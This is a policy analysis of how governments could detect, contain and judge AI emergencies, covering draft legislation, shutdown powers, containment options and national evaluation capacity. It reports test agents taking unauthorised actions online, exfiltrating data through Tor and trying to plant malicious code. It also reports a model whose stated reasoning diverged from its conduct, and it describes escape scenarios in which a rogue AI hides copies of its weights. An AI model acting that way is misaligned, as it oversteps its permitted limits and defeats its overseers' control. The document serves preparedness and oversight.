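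Anthropic's draft bill sets a stricter standard, requiring that the risk come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). A judge in Washington, DC would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

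The word "imminent" matters more than the number of deaths. An escaped agent idle on rented servers has clearly evaded its developer's controls, but a government lawyer would struggle to prove that it is about to kill 50 people. By the time the lawyer could prove it, removing the agent might be impossible.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June, Commerce did not need a judge to intervene. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

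The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, was introduced on July 23 and referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is sensible for a regulator with months to apply it, but few officials could apply it overnight. An update in November would create an Office of AI Security and add penalties relating to near misses, according to Bureau of AI.

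### Speed against protection from abuse

Supporters of executive power can point to how quickly an AI crisis might develop. An agent can open accounts faster than cloud companies can close them, and a court needs evidence that may not exist on the first day. Hugging Face, for example, spent days investigating without learning whose model had attacked it. Judges are also poorly equipped to assess whether a model can copy itself. A company can switch a model back on after a mistaken order, but if delay makes a loss of control irreversible, no later ruling can undo it. Supporters can also cite the June letter, which worked within hours on a Friday evening.

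The same letter is also the best evidence for the other side. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government may have been right about the danger, but the public could not tell whether the order was a response to a real emergency or a political punishment.

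A mistaken order can also weaken the response to the next crisis. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an unnamed cyber lawyer asked why any developer would volunteer for government tests if a disputed result could take its product offline. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, worried about cutting off American defenders who need the best tools, according to Digital Health Insights. His Democratic colleague Bennie Thompson criticised an "ad hoc" approach that leaves decisions to political appointees instead of experts.

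The larger fear is that a President could use a real or exaggerated AI crisis to gain lasting power. A lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI warns that AI crises would justify broad presidential action and that American courts have deferred to Presidents in emergencies since the Civil War. If so, a right to challenge emergency actions in court afterwards may offer less protection than it appears to. Being able to switch off everyone else's models would also help someone planning to seize power with AI.

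A government could let officials shut down an AI model first and require a judge to confirm the order within days. To compare the options, suppose a real crisis does 50 units of harm a day until the model is shut down, and a needless shutdown does 20 units a day. Suppose also that a court takes two days and always decides correctly, while officials acting alone take ten days to admit a mistake.

| Chance that the crisis is real | Court approves first | Officials act alone | Officials act, court reviews within two days |
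|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 150 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| 75% | 75 | 50 | 10 |

Acting first, with a quick review afterwards, has the lowest expected loss whenever the crisis is more than about 29% likely to be real. Below that, waiting for the court is better. The calculation uses invented numbers and assumes a judge could understand the evidence in two days and an abusive government would obey the ruling. It also leaves out the harm to trust from repeated false alarms. Even so, it favours a short temporary order over either extreme in most serious cases.

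A temporary power would be safer if its trigger were a fact that a judge could check. Bureau of AI objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough. A law could instead allow a 72-hour order when a frontier model is running on machines its developer doesn't control and the developer can't stop it within six hours. The judge would decide whether both conditions were met, which is much easier than predicting a catastrophe. Congress could require the government to publish the order and its reasons once the danger had passed. A narrow trigger would miss some crises that nobody had imagined, so a government would still need a broader power for them, with stricter review.

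### What European ministers-for-a-day struggled with

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have rehearsed some of these decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in each country. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

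Participants had no agreed threshold at which a growing number of AI-enabled attacks became a national emergency, so they spent time debating whether they were in a crisis instead of responding to the attacks. They had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They also didn't know which essential services were most exposed, which made it hard to decide whom to protect first. Their proposals included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems.

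The government's investment made the decision harder, because acting against FlowGPT meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. A ministry that has promoted an AI company therefore shouldn't decide alone whether to shut it down. Britain's technology department might face this conflict because it both promotes the AI industry and houses AISI.

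In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer, and ordering the company to take its model offline would no longer have stopped the attacks. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow for the crisis.

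The designers chose a state-backed developer and an open-weight rival, so it isn't surprising that participants worried about both. Three discussions also can't show how a real cabinet would behave. But each country could easily fix the lack of an agreed threshold before a crisis. Participants also found that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad public warning or silence, and a government can provide it without new legal powers.

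## Stopping the damage

Containment can be as small as closing one customer's account or as large as cutting off a region's power. Officials normally want the narrowest action that will work, but during an attack they may have to choose before they know which one that is.

| Action | Who can take it | How fast | What it breaks | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close accounts | The company hosting the model | Minutes, once it knows which accounts | The work of customers it blocks by mistake | The attackers open new accounts |
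| Restrict or withdraw a hosted model | The developer, and any cloud companies that resell the model | Hours | Everything that customers use the model for | The attackers switch models or have the weights |
| Cut off computing power | Cloud companies and data centres | Hours, or days if several countries are involved | Other services on the same machines | The AI is running on private or foreign machines |
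| Isolate networks | The organisations that own them, or internet providers | Minutes to hours | Remote monitoring, payments and ordering | The intruder is already inside |
| Shut down selected machinery | Operators, and sometimes manufacturers | Minutes to days | Whatever the machinery was doing | The attackers control the off switch |
| Run services by hand | Trained staff on site | Hours | Speed and output | There are too few trained staff |

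These are rough times for organisations that have prepared. A water company that has never listed its outside connections can't cut them in minutes.

### Accounts and models

An agent that uses a hosted model sends a request to the hosting company's servers at almost every step, so it stops soon after the company blocks its account. But any programs it has already planted will keep running, so a water company could find its pumps locked an hour after the last agent stopped.

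The company needs records to find an attacker's other accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The same records could help it recognise an attacker who returns under another name.

If there are too many accounts to find, the company can make the model refuse certain tasks for everyone, or withdraw it. The June 2026 order to Anthropic is good evidence that withdrawal can be fast. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and by 12:25 am Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) had reported that both models were off. Companies that resell a model also have to act. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's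 *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed on, so customers could use those instead.

Restoring the models took much longer. The government lifted its controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and most customers regained access the next day. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) puts the suspension at 19 days and reports that customers of the big cloud platforms had to wait longer. Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) reports that some American organisations got Mythos 5 back early under a separate government approval. A government could list beforehand the organisations that should regain access first, starting with hospitals, utilities and the security teams that protect them. It could also say in the order what the company must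 fix. The June letter gave no details of the security concern, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government then spent two weeks working with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

Planners can't learn from this episode whether a withdrawal stops attackers, because the dispute was about a possible weakness and Anthropic knew of no harm from it.

A company can withdraw a hosted model because every request goes through its servers, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 no longer need its developer to run it. Officials could still ask companies that sell access to open-weight models to stop offering a particular one. That would hinder attackers who lack the expensive chips needed to run the largest models, but it wouldn't affect a gang that had its own chips.

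Attackers can also switch from one company's hosted model to another's within minutes. If a government contacts only the first company, the attack may continue on another company's model, so the government needs a way to warn several companies at once.

### Computing power, networks and machinery

A cloud company can quickly turn off a customer's rented servers once it has identified them. If there is time, it should copy their memory first, because investigators will want it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. Officials would therefore rarely be able to stop it by closing just two or three.

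Victims of an attack can isolate their own systems. A water company can disconnect its control system from the office network and the internet, which stops new intruders whatever AI model they use. Engineers then can't monitor remote pumps without driving to them. Isolation fails if the intruder has left a program inside, or if the company overlooks a connection, such as a modem that a supplier installed years earlier. Internet providers can also block the addresses that an attack comes from, though AI agents can keep renting new ones.

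Machinery is harder to stop. A manufacturer might be able to halt its delivery robots or driverless cars with a software update, but attackers who have taken over the machines may have taken over the update system too. Stopping every car where it is would also block ambulances. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests building robots that stop unless they regularly receive a coded signal from a system that people control. The robot's hardware would enforce this, so software couldn't override it. But a fault in the system that sends the signal would stop every robot, and anyone who seized that system could stop them too.

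Running services by hand lets officials take the other steps without cutting off the public, though it doesn't remove the attacker. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them. Staffing often limits how much can be run this way. If a waterworks normally needs two people per shift but ten without its computers, keeping eleven works open for three shifts a day takes 330 people instead of 66.

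### Cyberattacks

The owners of the attacked machines can do much of the work of stopping a cyberattack, even if the attackers have an open-weight model. They isolate the affected systems, then patch them by installing a correction to the software. Isolation comes first because it is quick, while a patch may not exist yet. But without a patch, the attackers can return through the same gap as soon as the machines reconnect. Staff also have to change passwords, since an agent that has stolen one can get back in even after the gap is patched.

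Patching a waterworks is slower than patching a laptop because engineers have to test the patch on equipment that is supposed to run all day. Hurried updates can cause outages of their own, as some did in the United States in November 2026. A cautious company would patch one waterworks, watch it for a few hours and then patch the others.

To see how these actions fit together, suppose the gang attacking the water companies is using a hosted model through 40 accounts, each running ten agents.

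**The first hour**

At 6 am an official realises that the eleven breakdowns are one attack. The official overrules the police, who want the agents left running, and tells the model company to copy its records and close the accounts at once. They also tell every other waterworks to disconnect from the internet and switch to manual control. The main side effect is that the police can no longer watch the gang at work. Another hour of watching might have identified the gang, but a twelfth waterworks might also have broken down.

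By noon on the first day, the gang is using stolen bank cards to open 20 new accounts an hour. The company needs about two hours to spot each one, so about 40 are active at any moment (20 × 2), as many as at the start. The official could ask the company to withdraw the model. That would stop the agents until the gang found another model, but the engineers using it to look for the flaw in the water companies' software would lose it too.

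The official instead asks the company to stop accepting new customers. The gang now has to buy stolen accounts and can get only two an hour, which leaves four active at a time. The main side effect is that honest customers can't sign up. If those four accounts were still enough to stop another works, the official would have to ask for a withdrawal after all.

**The first week.** On the third day the gang moves to an open-weight model on rented servers. Restricting the hosted model no longer helps, so the official lets the company accept new customers again and asks two cloud companies to cut off the servers. The harder decision is when to reconnect the waterworks. Engineers have found the flaw but need until the sixth day to test and install the patch everywhere, so the official keeps the works on manual control until then. The main side effect is a week of reduced output, with exhausted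 staff and limits on household water use.

The official has to reverse one decision and extend another within the week. Each order should therefore have an expiry time and a named person who checks whether it is still helping.

### Biological attacks

If someone has used an AI model to make a pathogen, most of the response is public health work, such as testing, tracing contacts, isolating patients and developing vaccines. Blocking the model won't cure anyone already infected, but it might stop a second group from doing the same. The developer's records might also help scientists understand what the first group made.

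In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, Shenk and colleagues tested how 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts would approach such a crisis. The participants had to deal with both a global pandemic, caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus, and a race among several states and other groups to acquire similar weapons.

Their advice depended on how they judged a few disputed questions:

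- Does AI merely strengthen existing biological threats, or does it change them fundamentally?
- Is it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people likely to misuse them?
- What would deter other groups, and at what point should the United States escalate?
- How much scientific and commercial progress is it worth giving up for security?

The second question matters most for containment. Officials who agree about the outbreak can still give opposite advice about the AI, depending on how they answer it. If they think AI has made biological weapons accessible to many amateurs, they have a strong reason to restrict models, because there would be too many potential attackers to watch. Officials who think only a few skilled groups could use the help would rather find those groups and leave the models available to scientists working on a vaccine.

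Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted better intelligence, and monitoring of who was acquiring dangerous capabilities. The ranking shows what informed people thought they lacked, but the exercise couldn't measure whether an early-warning system would have saved lives. There is still a good independent reason to believe them, because if cases double every four days, an alarm eight days earlier leaves a quarter as many infected people to find.

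Early warning also helps whether the release was an accident or an attack. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise that NTI, an American security organisation, held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In it, extremists used AI to engineer a new enterovirus that infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. The police would have more to do than in RAND's scenario, but doctors would start with much the same tasks.

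Vaccines and drugs are the slowest part of the response. Since viruses in the same family are similar, researchers can prepare treatments for one member and adapt them when another appears. The Center for Health Security's *High-Risk Viral Families Medical Countermeasure Program* says this could produce vaccines, antivirals and tests in months instead of years. It estimates that stopping a pandemic like COVID-19 a month earlier would save the United States about $500 billion, or roughly $17 billion a day. A day's extra warning wouldn't necessarily end a pandemic a day sooner, but most surveillance programmes cost little compared with that figure.

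### Loss of control

A government that loses control of a model has far less experience to draw on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. The study describes firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient, and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

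They want governments to do the following:

- Agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.
- Share information more widely and track computing resources.
- Consider making companies report risks and incidents.
- Give AI companies' employees a safe way to report problems.
- Improve coordination between industries and between countries.
- Help protect model weights and important technical methods from theft.

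Nearly all of this has to happen before the crisis. For example, if officials already track which companies run large clusters of AI chips, they can call those companies on the first night instead of searching for them. But they would still need somebody who can recognise the escaped model on a rented machine. Somani and colleagues leave better methods of containment for developers and researchers to work out.

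A second RAND paper, *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning* (Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025), is about the institutions. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, it argues that planning is urgent and gives an initial outline of what governments need to have in place first. Institutions are a sensible place to begin, because some loss-of-control scenarios in Mengesha and colleagues' pilot needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and somebody has to be responsible for coordinating them.

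*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides responses into three classes by how much disruption they would cause. Class 0 covers anything up to shutting down a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure, such as power, over a wide area, which would probably affect food, water or medical care for billions of people.

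The class of action a government needs could depend on timing. The paper describes a short period after a capable model escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable servers. During those hours, a cloud company might be able to end the crisis with a Class 0 action. Once there are copies of the model on thousands of machines, even a Class 1 action might miss some.

Containment also doesn't remove the threat. An AI system working against its operators could hide copies of its weights on people's phones and computers, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease. If officials reconnected everything too early, they would face the same crisis again. The paper recommends neutralising the threat before relaxing containment, and restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. It doesn't explain how officials would know they had found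 the last copy. The only nearly certain method it offers is to replace the networks and computers, which it says governments are unlikely to do.

### When a shutdown could do more harm than the incident

A broad shutdown could easily hurt more people than the incident it was meant to stop. Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, offers a modest precedent. In May 2021, ransomware hit the company's business computers, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and filling stations in several states ran out. The company had reason to fear that the attack would spread, but the shutdown caused much of the public's trouble.

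The most extreme options look much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the United States might take alone against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse inside about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid didn't. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

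Another option is to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that route its traffic and look up its addresses, or by physically disconnecting equipment. Vermeer expects this to slow a rogue AI but probably not to stop it, because the internet has so many alternative routes. It would also cut off the people trying to respond. The third option is to release a specialised AI that hunts the rogue one, or that multiplies and competes with it for computing power. Nobody knows whether this would work, and the specialised AI might get out of control too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, which is a strong argument for acting early, while narrow measures could still succeed. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his conclusion doesn't apply to them.

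*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* answers the objection by proposing that the damage used to justify a class of containment be roughly as great as the damage the containment would do. It would reserve Class 2 for an imminent loss of human control, and would require very high confidence in the evidence and approval at the highest political level.

This rule needs care when an incident is growing. Suppose an attack has done $50 million of damage and the total doubles every day, while a shutdown would end the attack but cost $1 billion. If officials wait for the damage to exceed $1 billion, they will act on the fifth day, when it has reached $1.6 billion. The attack and shutdown will then cost $2.6 billion together, compared with $1.05 billion if officials had acted at once. They should therefore apply the rule to the damage they expect, allowing for the chance that the attack will stop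 by itself. If the attack will either end today or keep doubling the damage for five more days, acting at once has the lower expected cost when the chance of doubling is above about 39%.

Planners can also make the shutdown itself less harmful. For accidental failures, the paper recommends circuit breakers that are easy to reset, like the rules that pause stock trading when prices fall too fast, so that a false alarm causes only minutes of disruption. It doesn't generally recommend them for Class 2, where a false alarm could be catastrophic.

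The other approach is to prepare essential services to keep running without the systems a government may have to switch off. Officials can disconnect a network more freely if hospitals have paper records, working generators and two days of stored water. The paper suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. It adds that no state has acted on that research, and that the public can't tell whether US disaster plans would cope with a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure.

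## Judging whether government experts are good enough

On the first morning of the water attack, the official in charge may hear three conflicting accounts. The model's developer says it has blocked the gang, a security company says the agents are still active, and a professor on television says the AI is acting by itself. The government needs someone on its own staff who can find out who is right.

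Government experts would need to be able to do five things:

- *Test a model:* run it themselves and find out what it can do, without relying on the developer's results.
- *Read technical evidence:* go through logs, test results or a company's risk report and spot what is wrong or missing.
- *Attribute an attack:* trace it to a model, an operator and, if necessary, a state.
- *Carry out containment:* get a model, an account or a server switched off, and check that it is really off.
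- *Advise a minister:* explain which advice to trust, how sure they are, and what would change their minds.

Different tasks in an AI crisis call for different people. A machine-learning researcher may be good at testing models but bad at briefing a frightened minister. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended that the US government build up its expertise with people who could model threats and forecast AI abilities, as well as technical staff.

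Budgets and impressive CVs are weak evidence of competence. It is better to look at what a government has done and grade each ability as shown, partly shown or unproven. An ability is "shown" if the government has used it in a real case and outsiders can see the result. It is "partly shown" if the government has done something close, or has used the ability with serious gaps. It is "unproven" if the government has the staff or the legal power but no public example.

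### The American testing centre

The Commerce Department created CAISSI, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. When the Trump administration first renamed it in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

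The centre does much the same work as it did before it was renamed. It still tests models for dangerous abilities, and NIST also asks it to look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. More recently, it has also been asked to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That is a job for trade negotiators, and a small centre can't spare many people for it.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. That is little for emergency work. Keeping one specialist on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes just over five people, if each works 40 hours and loses a fifth of that time to leave, illness and training (168 / 40 / 0.8). One specialist each in hacking, biology and the models themselves would take about 16. If each costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the rota would use up roughly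 $4 million, before any spending on testing. Having specialists on call from home overnight would be much cheaper, and more realistic for a centre of this size.

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then changed its mind while he was still completing the hiring formalities, though ABC News describes him as hired and then fired within days. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but Commerce said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. It then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

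In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. ABC News compares CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and bases safety standards on them. A car maker that disagrees with a crash test can examine the data. Since CAISI stopped publishing, outside researchers have had no good way to catch its mistakes or judge whether it is competent.

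### Independence or influence

Critics of CAISI's informal reporting to the White House fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

In a crisis, a warning that reaches the President within an hour is far more useful than one that takes two days to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department. But the President also needs to know that the centre would have reported bad news about a favoured company. An informal arrangement makes that harder to know, because nobody outside it can tell who is allowed to change a report or whether anyone has.

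Public reports would be a useful check. CAISSI could brief the White House first and publish its findings 60 days later, with dangerous details removed. Staff would work knowing that outsiders would read their findings, and officials who altered those findings would risk being found out. The end of publication is therefore more worrying than the new reporting line.

In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the weakness in Fable's safeguards was. A trusted, independent centre could have settled much of the dispute by testing Fable alongside other public models and publishing the results.

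### Secret expertise, and losses at CISA

The United States may have far better experts than CAISI's budget suggests, because many of them do secret work. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, and it develops its methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency runs the government's classified cyber tests of models. Mitchell cites a report that the agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, when only about 40 organisations had access. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so at least some officials seem to have wanted the best model regardless of politics.

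Secret expertise is harder to use in an emergency, though. An analyst who understands how the agents got into the waterworks may be unable to tell its manager, who has no security clearance. University scientists can't check the analyst's reasoning. Intelligence agencies are also likely to know more about hacking than about pathogens or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

Outsiders also can't tell whose judgement informs some very technical decisions. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. To do that well, officials need to know what each model can do and how securely each company would keep it.

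CISA, which would help the victims of an attack, shrank from about 3,400 employees when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 to about 2,400 a year later, through layoffs, buyouts and early retirements. These totals don't show how many specialists left, but people with scarce technical skills find it easiest to get another job. A smaller agency might cope well with one damaged waterworks, but if eleven were damaged on the same night, each would need a team, and the hospitals they supply would need advice too. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

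### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI was founded in November 2023, the same month as its American counterpart, but has been much more stable. If CAISI's $10 million is an eighth of AISI's budget, AISI has about $80 million a year. It employs more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, but their source is the annual report of AISI's own department, so this isn't an independent assessment. Better evidence is that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's testing software, Inspect, when they could build or choose something else if it were poor.

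AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This began to matter in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The headline explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration dropped its request after 17 days, and developers could give AISI early access again (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

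Seventeen days is a short interruption in a normal year, but an entire crisis could happen in that time. A crisis is also when an American President would be most tempted to keep a model's weaknesses secret. AISI could still test publicly sold models, but it might know nothing about an unreleased model that had escaped.

AISI's advice reaches the top of government. In late November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had them publish it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain" about this (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also said there was no reliable evidence that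 today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

This is how experts should write to a minister. They gave a conclusion, admitted how unsure they were, and didn't exaggerate what their field can do. Burnham told a parliamentary committee about it on November 30. The same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It doesn't specify how much of this AISI will receive.

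Burnham has also volunteered AISI for more work, including drafting international standards, helping other countries and evaluating models for companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. A few of them are very hard to replace. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office said in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that a new adviser would follow "in due course". Having one person in both jobs gave the Prime Minister an adviser who knew the models at first hand, but it also meant that both posts became vacant at once when she stepped down. The Institute for Government also sees preparation for AI's risks as unfinished work for Burnham's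 government in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, published in December.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations online, including by trying to get malicious code into a public software project. Most of the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI wanted to see what a skilled attacker could do with the models, so it had given them internet access and had some of the developers' safeguards switched off. It has found no resulting harm.

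The incident is useful evidence because AISI had to notice, contain, investigate and disclose a small AI emergency of its own. The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the team began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It then searched all 122 runs and found unauthorised actions in 10 of them. AISI told GitHub, where most of the activity had happened, helped it clean up and contacted other people affected. AISI had made the report public by August 5.

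AISI noticed and disclosed its incident much faster than OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. But AISI was lucky that the agent used Tor, which security systems are quick to flag. An agent using ordinary web traffic might have carried on for longer.

The incident also exposed some poor engineering. Nobody was watching the agents while they worked, and the alert came from general network monitoring. Some tasks were set up wrongly, which gave the agents reason to think there was no permitted solution. AISI admits it accepted the risk of open internet access with older, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its staff would have to find mistakes like these in a company's safety plans. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, introduced the news with "It happened again", having seen AI companies make similar mistakes.

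A country with one testing body can lose much of its expertise at once. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then the White House had asked developers to withhold their new models. So from July 28 until about October 11, Britain lacked either its most demanding cyber tests or assured access to the newest models, and for part of that time both.

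The follow-up was impressive. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation and compared the model's written reasoning with what it did. They concluded that a model's justifications can be invalid, which makes monitoring harder. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated. Investigators in a real crisis would need to know this, because the model's reasoning might be the first evidence they got. Anthropic also did its own analysis, so outsiders can compare the two.

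### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers over developers than AISI or CAISI. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. Far fewer would be available to examine a dangerous model.

The office partly makes up for this by paying for outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It can also consult a scientific panel of independent experts, who may formally alert it to a dangerous model. This arrangement suits an investigation that lasts months. In an emergency, officials would need contracts that let them call a specialist at any hour, and someone on their own staff who could judge the specialist's answer.

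### The three governments compared

| Ability | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model | **Partly shown.** CAISSI has assessed China's GLM-5.2, and the NSA runs secret cyber tests | **Shown.** AISI finds weaknesses before release, and evaluators abroad use its software | **Unproven.** The AI Office may evaluate models, but there is no known example involving a frontier model |
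| Read technical evidence | **Partly shown.** CAISSI has published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, but has stopped releasing its safety reports | **Shown.** AISI reconstructed its July incident and published its own mistakes | **Unproven.** The office can demand evidence and consult its scientific panel |
| Attribute an attack | **Partly shown.** The FBI and intelligence agencies have long experience with human hackers, but OpenAI identified the agents in the Hugging Face case | **Partly shown.** The government suspects that AI tools helped in November's attack on the pensions ministry, and is still investigating | **Unproven.** National governments hold most of the intelligence |
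| Carry out containment | **Partly shown.** Commerce got two models withdrawn within hours, but CISA has lost about three in ten of its staff | **Partly shown.** AISI stopped its own agents within an hour, but can't give orders to a developer | **Unproven.** The Commission can order a model off the market, but isn't known to have done so |
| Advise a minister | **Unproven.** CAISSI has no permanent director, and the public can't see what it tells the White House | **Partly shown.** AISI's letter was candid and Burnham acted on it, but nobody was waiting for an answer within the hour | **Unproven.** The office advises the Commission, while national leaders would make most emergency decisions |

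The American grades could be too low if the secret agencies are as good as their budgets suggest. The British grade for attribution is based on little evidence. The Prime Minister's Office said that the speed and nature of the attack on the pensions ministry suggested the use of AI tools. That is a reasonable guess about the method, but it does little to identify the attacker.

The best evidence that a government can examine a model comes from Britain, but the developers and servers are within US jurisdiction. American officials might therefore act quickly but order the wrong model offline, while British experts might identify the right one without having the power to get it shut down.

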